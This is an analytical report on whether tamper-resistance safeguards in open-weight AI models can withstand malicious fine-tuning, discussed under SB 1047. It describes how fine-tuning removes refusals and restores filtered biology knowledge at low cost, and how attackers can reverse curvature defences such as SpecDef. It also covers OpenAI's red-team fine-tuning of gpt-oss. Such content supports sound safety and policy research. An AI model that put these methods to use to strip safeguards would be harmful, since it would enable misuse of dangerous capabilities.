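At the largest size, suppression made the attack about 20 times longer than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The first column of results is less reassuring, because a model nine times larger needed slightly less text to recover from filtering. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too short to cover medicine, so much of the measured recovery is probably the model adapting to the way medical papers are written. After a longer attack, the suppressed models still did worse on actual medical questions than the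 models with filtering alone.

The attack costs very little in every case. Training a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3×10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one H100, and costs about three cents. If the number of tokens kept growing with model size at the same rate, a model a thousand times larger would need about 400 million tokens, and the training would cost about $5,000. That extrapolation is too long to deserve much weight, but it suggests that suppression would have to improve much faster than this trend before the cost of computing became a problem for someone with $10 million.

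### What money can put back

Running O'Brien and colleagues' 305-million-token attack on a model with 100 billion active parameters would cost about $370 in computing, or about 0.004% of a $10 million budget.

The training text may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they suggest that good training material could become the main bottleneck. The lone microbiologist with less than $1,000 could not afford that, but it is 2 percent of $10 million. The comparison is imperfect because WMDP covers knowledge its creators considered safe enough to publish. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm it makes possible.

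How much the money helps depends on where the missing knowledge is. Developers filter text collected mostly from the public internet, so an attacker with $10 million can find much of the same material and pay specialists to select it. Access matters more for unpublished results or restricted databases, since the attacker needs someone to hand them over or a way to steal them. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling such data. Training their models on other virus families did not let them predict the properties of a missing one, so controlling the data gave considerable control over the capability. For viral proteins, however, they note that most of the relevant data is already public. Filtering also does little about practical laboratory know-how that was never in the text.

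The attacker can also skip the training and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the summaries.

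A search tool could supply such text automatically, at almost no cost, but it can only find what somebody has made available to it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would then add little, because a person could use the same search tool. That is true when the answer is in the summary of one paper, but less clear when it has to be pieced together from fifty papers that a layman cannot follow, which their questions did not test. The bill's sponsors had this harder case in mind when they said that turning obscure virology papers into a usable plan would count as a harm. A filtered model might do that badly because it lacks the background to judge what it reads, but no experiment described here settles whether it would.

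Filtering would still help the developer in court. If an attacker had to collect the dangerous knowledge himself and train it into the model, the developer could argue that the model contributed little that other open-weight models would not have. The argument would be much weaker if the filtered model were far better at reasoning than those models, because the attacker would be adding a few facts to a reasoning ability he could not get elsewhere.

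### Biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as how a particular virus behaves. It works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey, because a model can pick these up from almost any part of the data. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse.

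Even in biology, the separation is imperfect. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, removing medicine also made the models somewhat worse at biology questions, though much less than at medical ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that results depend on how a developer filters. It cites a finding that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, was ineffective.

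Most of the ways to cause $500 million of damage with a model involve computers rather than biological viruses, and there is little evidence on whether a model can be released without that kind of knowledge. In the most direct test, Roland and colleagues tried to separate four subjects from the rest of a model: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. They gave the model a small removable module for each subject. Training on cybersecurity text always updated the cybersecurity module but updated the shared part of the model only about half the time. Deleting the module afterwards removed much of what the model had learned about the subject.

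This worked about as well as filtering for the four subjects, in a model with 800 million parameters. Fine-tuning also restored the deleted subjects more slowly than unlearned ones, although the attacker had only about 500,000 tokens to train on. The result is the best evidence that a developer can isolate cybersecurity. But the cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into anything. The shared part of the model was also still trained on ordinary computer code, which can teach a model a lot about attacking software.

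Hacking skill would probably survive filtering. A programmer who repairs a security flaw first has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it. Several steps in the attack on AISI's simulated company network, such as surveying the machines and moving between them, are close to what a system administrator does every day. Removing everything that teaches these skills would make a model bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

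Removing documents also doesn't stop a model from learning skills by practice. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at writing and fixing software, and that training probably makes them better at attacking it too. An attacker can use the same kind of training after release. Because a computer can score hacking attempts automatically, the attacker needs practice targets more than secret text. In biology, by contrast, a filter at least forces the attacker to find the missing material.

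Fraud is even harder to filter out. A model learns to write a convincing letter from a bank from millions of ordinary letters, and a developer cannot remove those letters without removing the model's ability to write.

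## Is a guarantee mathematically impossible?

Researchers have defeated most of the defences they tested, but that does not prove that every possible defence would fail. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped to develop the practice of fine-tuning language models, made a stronger claim in June 2024, while the California legislature was amending SB 1047. He argued that no developer could give an assurance about a released model's safety, and that politicians could do nothing about this because "It's math".

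### Howard's argument

Howard (2024), in *Politicians can’t change math*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A model is a mathematical function that depends on a list of numbers.
2. Anyone who receives a released model can change the numbers, and nobody can stop them.
3. Changing the numbers changes how the model behaves.
4. Therefore, nobody can give an assurance that a released model won't be used to cause harm.
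5. Therefore, people must choose between assurance that models are harmless and access to models outside the big technology companies.

He compared SB 1047 to a law requiring a microwave manufacturer to promise, under penalty of perjury, that its product would cause no harm even after someone had modified up to 25 percent of it. No manufacturer would sell microwaves under such a law, so people would have to take their food to a microwaving service.

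The bill set its limit at 25 percent of the original training compute. Howard wrote this correctly, but eleven days later he described the limit as 25 percent of the weights. The difference matters because the number of weights changed is a poor guide to what the change cost. Howard himself says that changing less than 0.1 percent of the weights can transform a model's behaviour.

His earlier article, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model whose answers denied that Taiwan had ever been a country and called the detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. After other people fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of its original training time, its answers called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

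The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and whose members include IBM and Meta, made a similar objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. One clause of the bill counted any hazardous capability that third-party experts could bring out by modifying a model. The Alliance argued that this requirement was "nearly impossible to meet" because such modifications "could introduce almost anything".

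### Where the argument fails

The first two steps are true. The third is false if it means that every change to the numbers affects the model's answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies it by 200 and then by 0.03. Howard's argument needs only the weaker claim that some changes affect the answers, which nobody disputes. But one of the defences described below depends on changes that leave the answers the same.

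The fourth step does not follow, because someone may be able to change a model without being able to make it dangerous for $10 million. Suppose a developer published 100 billion random numbers, arranged as the weights of a model. In principle, someone could change them into the weights of the most dangerous model of that size. Howard's premises all hold here, so his argument implies that the developer could give no assurance about the random numbers either. But to find the right values, the attacker would have to pay for a model's entire training.

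Howard's conclusion concerns "harm" of any kind, and nobody can promise that a small model will never write an insulting letter. SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, and a developer could safely promise that a weak model will not cause one, even after it is modified. The smallest model in TamperBench would meet that standard even without its refusals.

The Qwen example shows how cheaply fine-tuning can change what a model will write. But the model had probably learned about Xinjiang in its original training, so the example doesn't show how much it would cost to add a capability that a model lacks.

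The AI Alliance's objection was stronger. The experts' clause allowed an unlimited budget, and with that, "almost anything" is not much of an exaggeration. The June amendments removed the clause, which made the objection much weaker.

The choice Howard poses between assurance and access has the same flaw as his fourth step. The public can have both with a weak model, and may be able to have both with a capable one, depending on how much the modification costs.

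### A repaired argument

A definition from Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, makes the missing step precise. For a released model g and a level of performance p on some task, they define the adaptation cost as

> C(g → p) = the cost of the cheapest procedure that brings g to performance p

The cost includes failed attempts, so an attacker who has to try forty settings pays for all forty. Let p be the performance at which the model could make a critical harm possible. If C(g → p) is above $10 million, an attacker with that budget cannot reach p by modifying the model. Howard's premises establish only that the model can be changed at some price.

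To reach his conclusion, the argument needs premises about capability and cost:

1. Anyone can download the weights and modify them.
2. Without its safeguards, the model could make a critical harm possible, either as it is or after less than $10 million of further training.
3. No safeguard in the weights raises the total cost of the modification above $10 million.
4. Therefore, an attacker with $10 million and the necessary skill can turn the released model into one that could make a critical harm possible.

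This argument is valid, but it is no longer purely mathematical. Its second premise is about a particular model, so someone has to establish it by testing. The third premise is a general claim about safeguards, and a theorem could support it.

### Why curvature slows training

The closest result to a proof of impossibility is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the February 2026 paper in which Rosati and colleagues tested how quickly models relearn biology. They also studied how much a developer can slow an attacker's training, and whether the attacker can speed it up again.

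The loss is like a landscape in which each point is a possible set of weights and the height is how badly the model does on the attacker's task. Each training step moves downhill by a distance equal to the slope multiplied by the learning rate. If the ground curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side. The next step overshoots by even more, and the model soon produces nonsense. To avoid this, the attacker must keep the learning rate near or below 1/L, where L is the sharpest curvature.

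The same low learning rate applies in every direction, including those where the slope is gentle and the attacker has far to go. Suppose a valley has a curvature of 10 across and 1 along its floor. At a learning rate of 1/10, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance along the floor, so seven steps cover more than half the original distance. If the curvature across the valley is 10,000 instead, the learning rate falls to 1/10,000, and covering half the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

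For a bowl-shaped landscape, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

> √(2 × L × d² ÷ ε) steps

where d is the distance between the released weights and the ones the attacker wants. A developer could try to increase d, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and earlier attempts to increase the distance have failed. The developer could also try to trap the attacker in a valley with no good exit. Such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrated on L.

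### How SpecDef works

The SpecDef method (short for spectral deformation) raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It works like replacing multiplication by 2 and then by 3 with multiplication by 200 and then by 0.03. Both versions multiply the input by 6. But adding 0.01 to the second number changes the overall multiplier from 6 to 6.02 in the original version and from 6 to 8 in the new one. The same adjustment has a hundred times the effect, and the curvature in that direction is ten thousand times greater.

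In a real model, each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights called a matrix, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. The amounts of stretching are called the matrix's singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α, then inserts extra layers that shrink the result by the same factor. An attacker who uses an ordinary learning rate then overshoots. Lowering the rate enough to avoid that makes the updates too small for the computer's number format to register.

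Applying the method to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds. Utility scores changed by no more than about one point, even when α was a billion. With α at 10,000, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on biology questions broke the model within about 13 steps at every learning rate tested, and its final scores were no better than guessing. Three training methods that adjust for curvature also failed once α was large enough.

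SpecDef was far more effective than the earlier defences in the same tests, but it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. For example, a law firm could not train the protected model on its contracts.

### What an informed attacker can undo

These results apply to people who don't know about the defence or don't try to remove it. Rosati and colleagues proved two theorems about attackers who know about it and try to remove it.

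The weight matrices are the only place where a developer can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's answers. The proof assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that its other components respond to small changes in a limited way, which is roughly true of standard language models. Any defence that relies on raising the curvature in this way must therefore leave very large singular values in the weights.

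The second theorem gives the cost of reducing them. If M is the largest singular value in a model with n layers, an attacker who adds at most (k − 1) × n layers can reduce it to

> M^(1/k)

without changing the model's answers. If M is a million, tripling the number of layers brings it down to 100. If the developer raises M to a trillion, the attacker has to make the model six times as deep to reach 100 again. The developer has multiplied M by a million, but the attacker's model has only doubled in size. This is the reverse of encryption, where the defender has the advantage.

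Rosati and colleagues tried this on a small model whose refusals normally disappeared within ten steps of fine-tuning. They applied SpecDef to all its layers, which increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defence multiplied the model's size again, by about 4 when α was 100,000, 6 when it was a million and 10 when it was 10 million. One of these enlargements raised the average time for a training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

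These costs are small for an attacker with $10 million. If SpecDef made the $1.40 attack described earlier ten times as expensive, the attack would cost $14.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers defences that slow training through curvature. Rosati and colleagues apply it more broadly, to any method that increases the number of steps an attacker needs. That conclusion also relies on their argument against the other two approaches, which is weaker than a proof because it draws on general results and past failures. They acknowledge that they know of no alternative to singular values and so assume developers use them.

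A defence can also increase the computing resources each training step needs. Sakamoto and colleagues proposed one called DLR-Lock, which exploits the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training must keep them to work out how to adjust the weights. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of the model with deep stacks of very narrow layers that do the same job with about the same number of weights. Running the modified model takes little extra memory, but training it takes much more.

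If the original block handles lists of d numbers and the narrow layers compress them to r, the cost of simple fine-tuning rises at least in proportion to d ÷ r, provided that these blocks account for most of the memory. Sakamoto and colleagues also tried several attacks designed for this defence, and none made fine-tuning cheap again. This is encouraging, but the increase is far too small to meet SB 1047's ten-million-dollar threshold. If d were 4,096 and r were 64, the ratio would be 64, and a $1.40 attack would cost about $90. Honest users would also pay the extra cost.

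The February theorem doesn't cover data filtering either, because filtering aims to remove the information the attacker wants rather than slow his training. In an October follow-up, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that removing information cannot provide a guarantee by itself, using a model simple enough to check by hand.

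The model multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight a. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always outputs 0. The attacker wants it to output x, which requires a = 1. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1 and completes the attack, even though the released model contained no information about the right answers.

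They also tested the filtered and unfiltered models from "Deep Ignorance". A quick change to the filtered model's weights, which needed no training and left its answers the same, made it learn much faster. After 293 updates, it scored 69 percent on the biology questions used in the attack, about the same as the unmodified, unfiltered model. Without the change, it scored 59 percent.

Rosati and colleagues' data do not fully support their suggestion that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can make such changes. On questions the models had not been trained on, the altered filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent, although results varied enough across three repetitions that the gap is uncertain. They conclude more carefully that removing information can be useful but cannot certify resistance. Certifying resistance would require proving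 a limit on how much progress an attacker can make throughout the training, and nobody has derived such a limit for a large model.

### The retraining limit

One limit applies to every safeguard in the weights, however clever. An attacker can always ignore the released model and train an equally capable one without the safeguard. Therefore

> C(g → p) ≤ the cost of training an equal model from scratch

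Sakamoto and colleagues define the problem so that the attacker has much less money than retraining would cost, since no defence can stop an attacker who can afford to retrain. They make the same assumption about distillation, which is training a new model to imitate the released model's outputs, because it costs roughly as much as retraining. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which covers the protection of image generators, also excludes attackers who train a replacement on a model's outputs, because no defence in the weights can stop them even in principle.

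*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) presented this limit as a goal before it came to be seen as a problem. It described the ideal protected model as one so costly to adapt that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". A perfect safeguard would force the adversary to spend as much as training a new model costs, but no more.

On the day of release, retraining a model covered by SB 1047 costs at least ten times the attacker's $10 million, so the limit does not rule out a safeguard that holds against him. But training methods improve, and the cost of matching a given model falls. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years until a model that cost $100 million can be matched for $10 million is

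> ln(10) ÷ ln(f)

At threefold a year, that is about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it is about 1.3 years.

Most estimates of f come from a 2024 study by Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds the estimate to three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about two to six. The sixfold rate is therefore near the fast end of the study's interval rather than a separate finding. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of up to sixtyfold.

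| Fall in cost each year | Years until $10 million matches a $100 million model | Years until it matches a $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the interval) | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 2.7 times (central estimate) | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 times (highest published estimate) | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The table assumes that computing prices stay the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds growth of about 1.3 times a year in the computing a dollar buys. Combined with the threefold rate, this would shorten the wait for a $100 million model from 2.1 to 1.7 years. But the rental price of an H100 barely changed between mid-2025 and late 2026, so it would be unwise to count on that growth.

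Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, did better on most public tests and took about a sixth of the training compute. If the two models had been equally good, the compute needed to train a model of that quality would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar trend in the price of running open-weight models, rather than training them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three a year.

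There are good reasons to distrust all of these rates. Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it estimates to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, so rates measured on ever larger runs may overstate how much cheaper small runs become. This matters less for an attacker with $10 million than for a hobbyist, because $10 million still pays for a large run.

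These rates also leave out the attacker's spending on data, staff and failed runs. But he doesn't need a model that equals the original at everything. If he wants only hacking skill, a cheaper specialist model may be enough.

### A true promise that protects nobody

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and releases it with a perfect safeguard. If training costs fall threefold a year, then a little over two years later an attacker can spend $10 million to train an equally capable model with no safeguard. The developer's claim that nobody with $10 million can use the original model to cause a critical harm is still true, and under SB 1047 the developer would not be responsible for a model the attacker trained independently. But the safeguard does not protect anyone from the attacker's model.

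If the attacker instead distils the released model, the claim becomes false, because he has used the model to make his own. The copy lacks the lock on the original weights, so he can remove any refusals it has learned at the usual low price. A claim meant to cover distillation must therefore state how long it holds as well as the budget it covers.

Protection can end long before either date. Henderson and colleagues observed that an attacker who finds one model locked can switch to an equally capable one that is not. The safeguard therefore protects the public only until somebody publishes such a model, which may take only months. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them.

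### No known method or no possible method?

According to Rosati and colleagues, there is currently "no known method" that definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. But nobody has proved that such a method is impossible against attackers who have less money than retraining would cost. Howard's claim that no method could possibly provide assurance about a released model therefore goes further than the research supports.

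The difference matters because a defence may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Sakamoto and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network to keep giving the same answers while becoming harder to fine-tune, as judged by two simple measures. They tried 29 ways of balancing the two aims at each of three learning rates, and every attempt failed. Suitable networks did exist, because the trick of multiplying by 200 and then by 0.03 produces one. But an informed attacker can recognise and reverse that trick, so it is useless against them. The defender needs an equally effective solution that is hidden, and ordinary training does not find one.

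Some possible defenses remain untested. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers might get stronger resistance by training against tampering for much longer, starting before the model is finished, or preparing for a wider variety of attacks. Rosati and colleagues point to approaches from computer security, such as encryption that permits only certain computations and hardware that checks what is running on it. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* described research on mathematically verifiable security for models as promising in concept, but nobody had demonstrated such security on a frontier model.

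These possibilities don't help developers who want to release a dangerous model today, because they can use only methods that exist. Whether assurance is mathematically impossible or the method is merely unknown matters more to legislators. They could never reasonably require something impossible, but they could change the law's requirements when somebody finds a method.

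## Can a developer test the worst case before release?

A developer whose safeguards won't last can plan for their removal. It builds the most dangerous version of its model that it can, tests that version, and releases the original only if the dangerous version's capabilities stay below some limit. Its promise of safety then depends on what the model still can't do after an attacker modifies it. This approach fits SB 1047's testing rules, which also covered modified models.

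OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on August 5, 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company released the models.

### An attacker with OpenAI's tools

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a seven-figure computing budget (anywhere from $1 million to just under $10 million), but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's own researchers, whom few real attackers could match, acted as the attacker, using the training software behind the company's reasoning models.

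OpenAI imagined an expert attacker but judged the biology version by how much it would help novices. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology, one below Critical, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they could already get.

The team first gave the model further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For the biology version, they also trained the model on answering biology questions and searching the web. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model trailed human experts most at this task.

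The team trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a small system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### What the tests found

OpenAI used four main biology tests and compared the models with scientists who held relevant doctorates.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
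|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the baseline |

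The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which covers a slightly different version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, in which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

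Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser. The released model had scored zero on the questions that required long written answers because it refused to answer them.

Fine-tuning did even less for hacking. On the professional challenges, the model's score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model completed a single scenario without hints. (OpenAI's two documents disagree about whether hints were enough.)

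The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It usually failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, and Wallace and colleagues thought this was why a little more training made so little difference. If they are right, an attacker gains less from fine-tuning when the developer has already done most of the useful training, but the evidence comes from only one model and a few hundred practice challenges.

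### Was the modified model really below High?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company gave this as its first reason for the release.

Such a test finds only what one team managed to achieve. Let s be the modified model's score, s* the best score that any attacker within the budget could reach, and T the score at which the model becomes too dangerous to release. The test shows that s is below T. The developer needs s* to be below T as well, which means that

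> s* − s < T − s

The left side is what the testers missed, and the right side is their safety margin. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that its hacking results were probably lower bounds, since better tools or training could raise them substantially. Nobody can directly measure what the testers missed, so the margin has to be large.

Outsiders cannot tell how large the margin was. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. It also described the decision as holistic, based on threat models and available safeguards as well as test scores.

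A model roughly as good as o3 was below the High limit in biology, but probably not far below it. OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High in biology. METR described o3 as close to High because it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, so the classification depended heavily on that test. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the decision because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

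METR reviewed the fine-tuning method, not whether OpenAI should release the model, and its recommendations were limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted about half of the 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six METR had marked as urgent. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. The reference concerned OpenAI's response on the missing thresholds.

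Even if the model had scored well below High, OpenAI's tests would not have covered everything in SB 1047. None of them estimated damage in dollars or measured how well the model could defraud people. OpenAI also did not train a version for self-improvement, the third kind of capability it tracks, because it thought the model was far from High and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

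### Would ten million dollars have bought more?

OpenAI's seven-figure range runs from $1 million, a tenth of SB 1047's $10 million, to just under that amount. The range describes the imagined attacker's budget, and OpenAI may have spent less on the experiment itself. The model card left cost estimates for later.

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6.2 million at the November 2026 rental price. Someone with $10 million and enough expertise could therefore have paid for the computing to train a similar model without any safeguards. OpenAI's assumption that the attacker lacked the computing to do this does not hold for an attacker with the bill's $10 million budget.

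OpenAI demonstrated the method on gpt-oss-120b, which, by the same arithmetic, cost far too little for SB 1047 to cover. For a covered model, $10 million would be less than a tenth of the original training cost, so an attacker could change it less relative to its size. But the model would also start much closer to the danger level.

More money could have fixed several weaknesses in the experiment. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could spend several million dollars on specialists to fill these gaps and take much longer than 14 business days. OpenAI's researchers probably had better training methods than such an attacker, but worse data and less time.

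METR also points out that its review left out richer organisations that might make the model more dangerous by accident. Its example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then build on that version without paying for the retraining. Under SB 1047, the original developer might still have been responsible for the result.

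### The ceiling can rise after release

Wallace and colleagues did test some cheap ways of improving the finished model's performance. In biology, they asked it each question many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. In hacking, they had it choose among several possible next steps, and separately trained it on another model's successful solutions. Neither hacking method added more than four percentage points.

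Simply retrying was more effective but slow. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That might be practical for someone searching published software for flaws on their own computer, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the victim.

These results apply to the methods of August 2025. Many of the model's failures came from poor use of time and tools, a weakness that better software around a model might reduce. ARTEX, released in July 2026, shows that attackers can get new software of this kind for free. New training methods may also help them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have greatly improved models beyond their advertised abilities by fine-tuning them on a few examples and letting them reason for longer. They also list kinds of modification that researchers have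 studied less than fine-tuning, such as merging two models.

A developer can repeat the test when a better method appears, but if an open-weight model then fails, the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues report that users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. A test before release therefore has to allow for improvements in method for as long as the copies remain useful, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much improvement its margin would cover.

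### How much did gpt-oss add?

OpenAI's second reason for releasing gpt-oss was marginal risk. It compared the model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). In biology, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, its results were too close to those of the other three models to rank them. Both the fine-tuned version and the version without malicious fine-tuning were clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

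If anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model for harm and given it a web browser, but it did not fine-tune the other three, which an attacker could also have improved. These tests are stronger evidence that gpt-oss added little than that it was safely below High.

However, the answer depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned model. These releases from two other companies lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, but not the total risk from open-weight models.

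A series of small steps can add up in this way to a large one. Let p₀ be an attacker's chance of success with the best open model today, and suppose that every developer agrees to release a model only if it raises that chance by at most m. After n releases, the chance can be as high as

> p₀ + n × m

If m is 2 percentage points, fifteen releases can add 30 points even if every developer follows the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical without a clear jump in any single release, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk too. A limit such as High can stop this increase, but a rule about marginal risk can't do so by itself.

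Another remedy is to measure every model against a baseline that other developers' releases don't change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, used ordinary internet search as the baseline. The researchers asked people with only a little relevant education to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had an AI model from the start, another never did, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

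Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons. The study did not test a maliciously fine-tuned open model, and writing a good plan is much easier than building a working weapon. But it measured what people gained from a model, whereas OpenAI had to infer this from the model's test scores. Its baseline would also have stayed the same if a rival had released a model halfway through the study.

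Under a search-engine baseline, developers may have to answer for harms that somebody else's open model already makes possible. SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information fell between the two baselines, since it applied only to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer could therefore point to information available from smaller open models, but not to information available only from another covered model.

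### Did other developers follow?

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss, released seven months earlier, was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They added that there was still no standard procedure for such tests. Without one, a developer could choose a weak attack and report a reassuring result.

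Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. A compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's safety policy did not require a full assessment because the model was generally less capable than Muse Spark, the hosted model from which Meta had distilled it. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

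Meta based only the first of these ratings on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. It inferred the other two from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same ratings. The inference is reasonable for the model as released, but weaker for a version that someone has trained specifically for hacking. The card reports no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version in any of the three areas.

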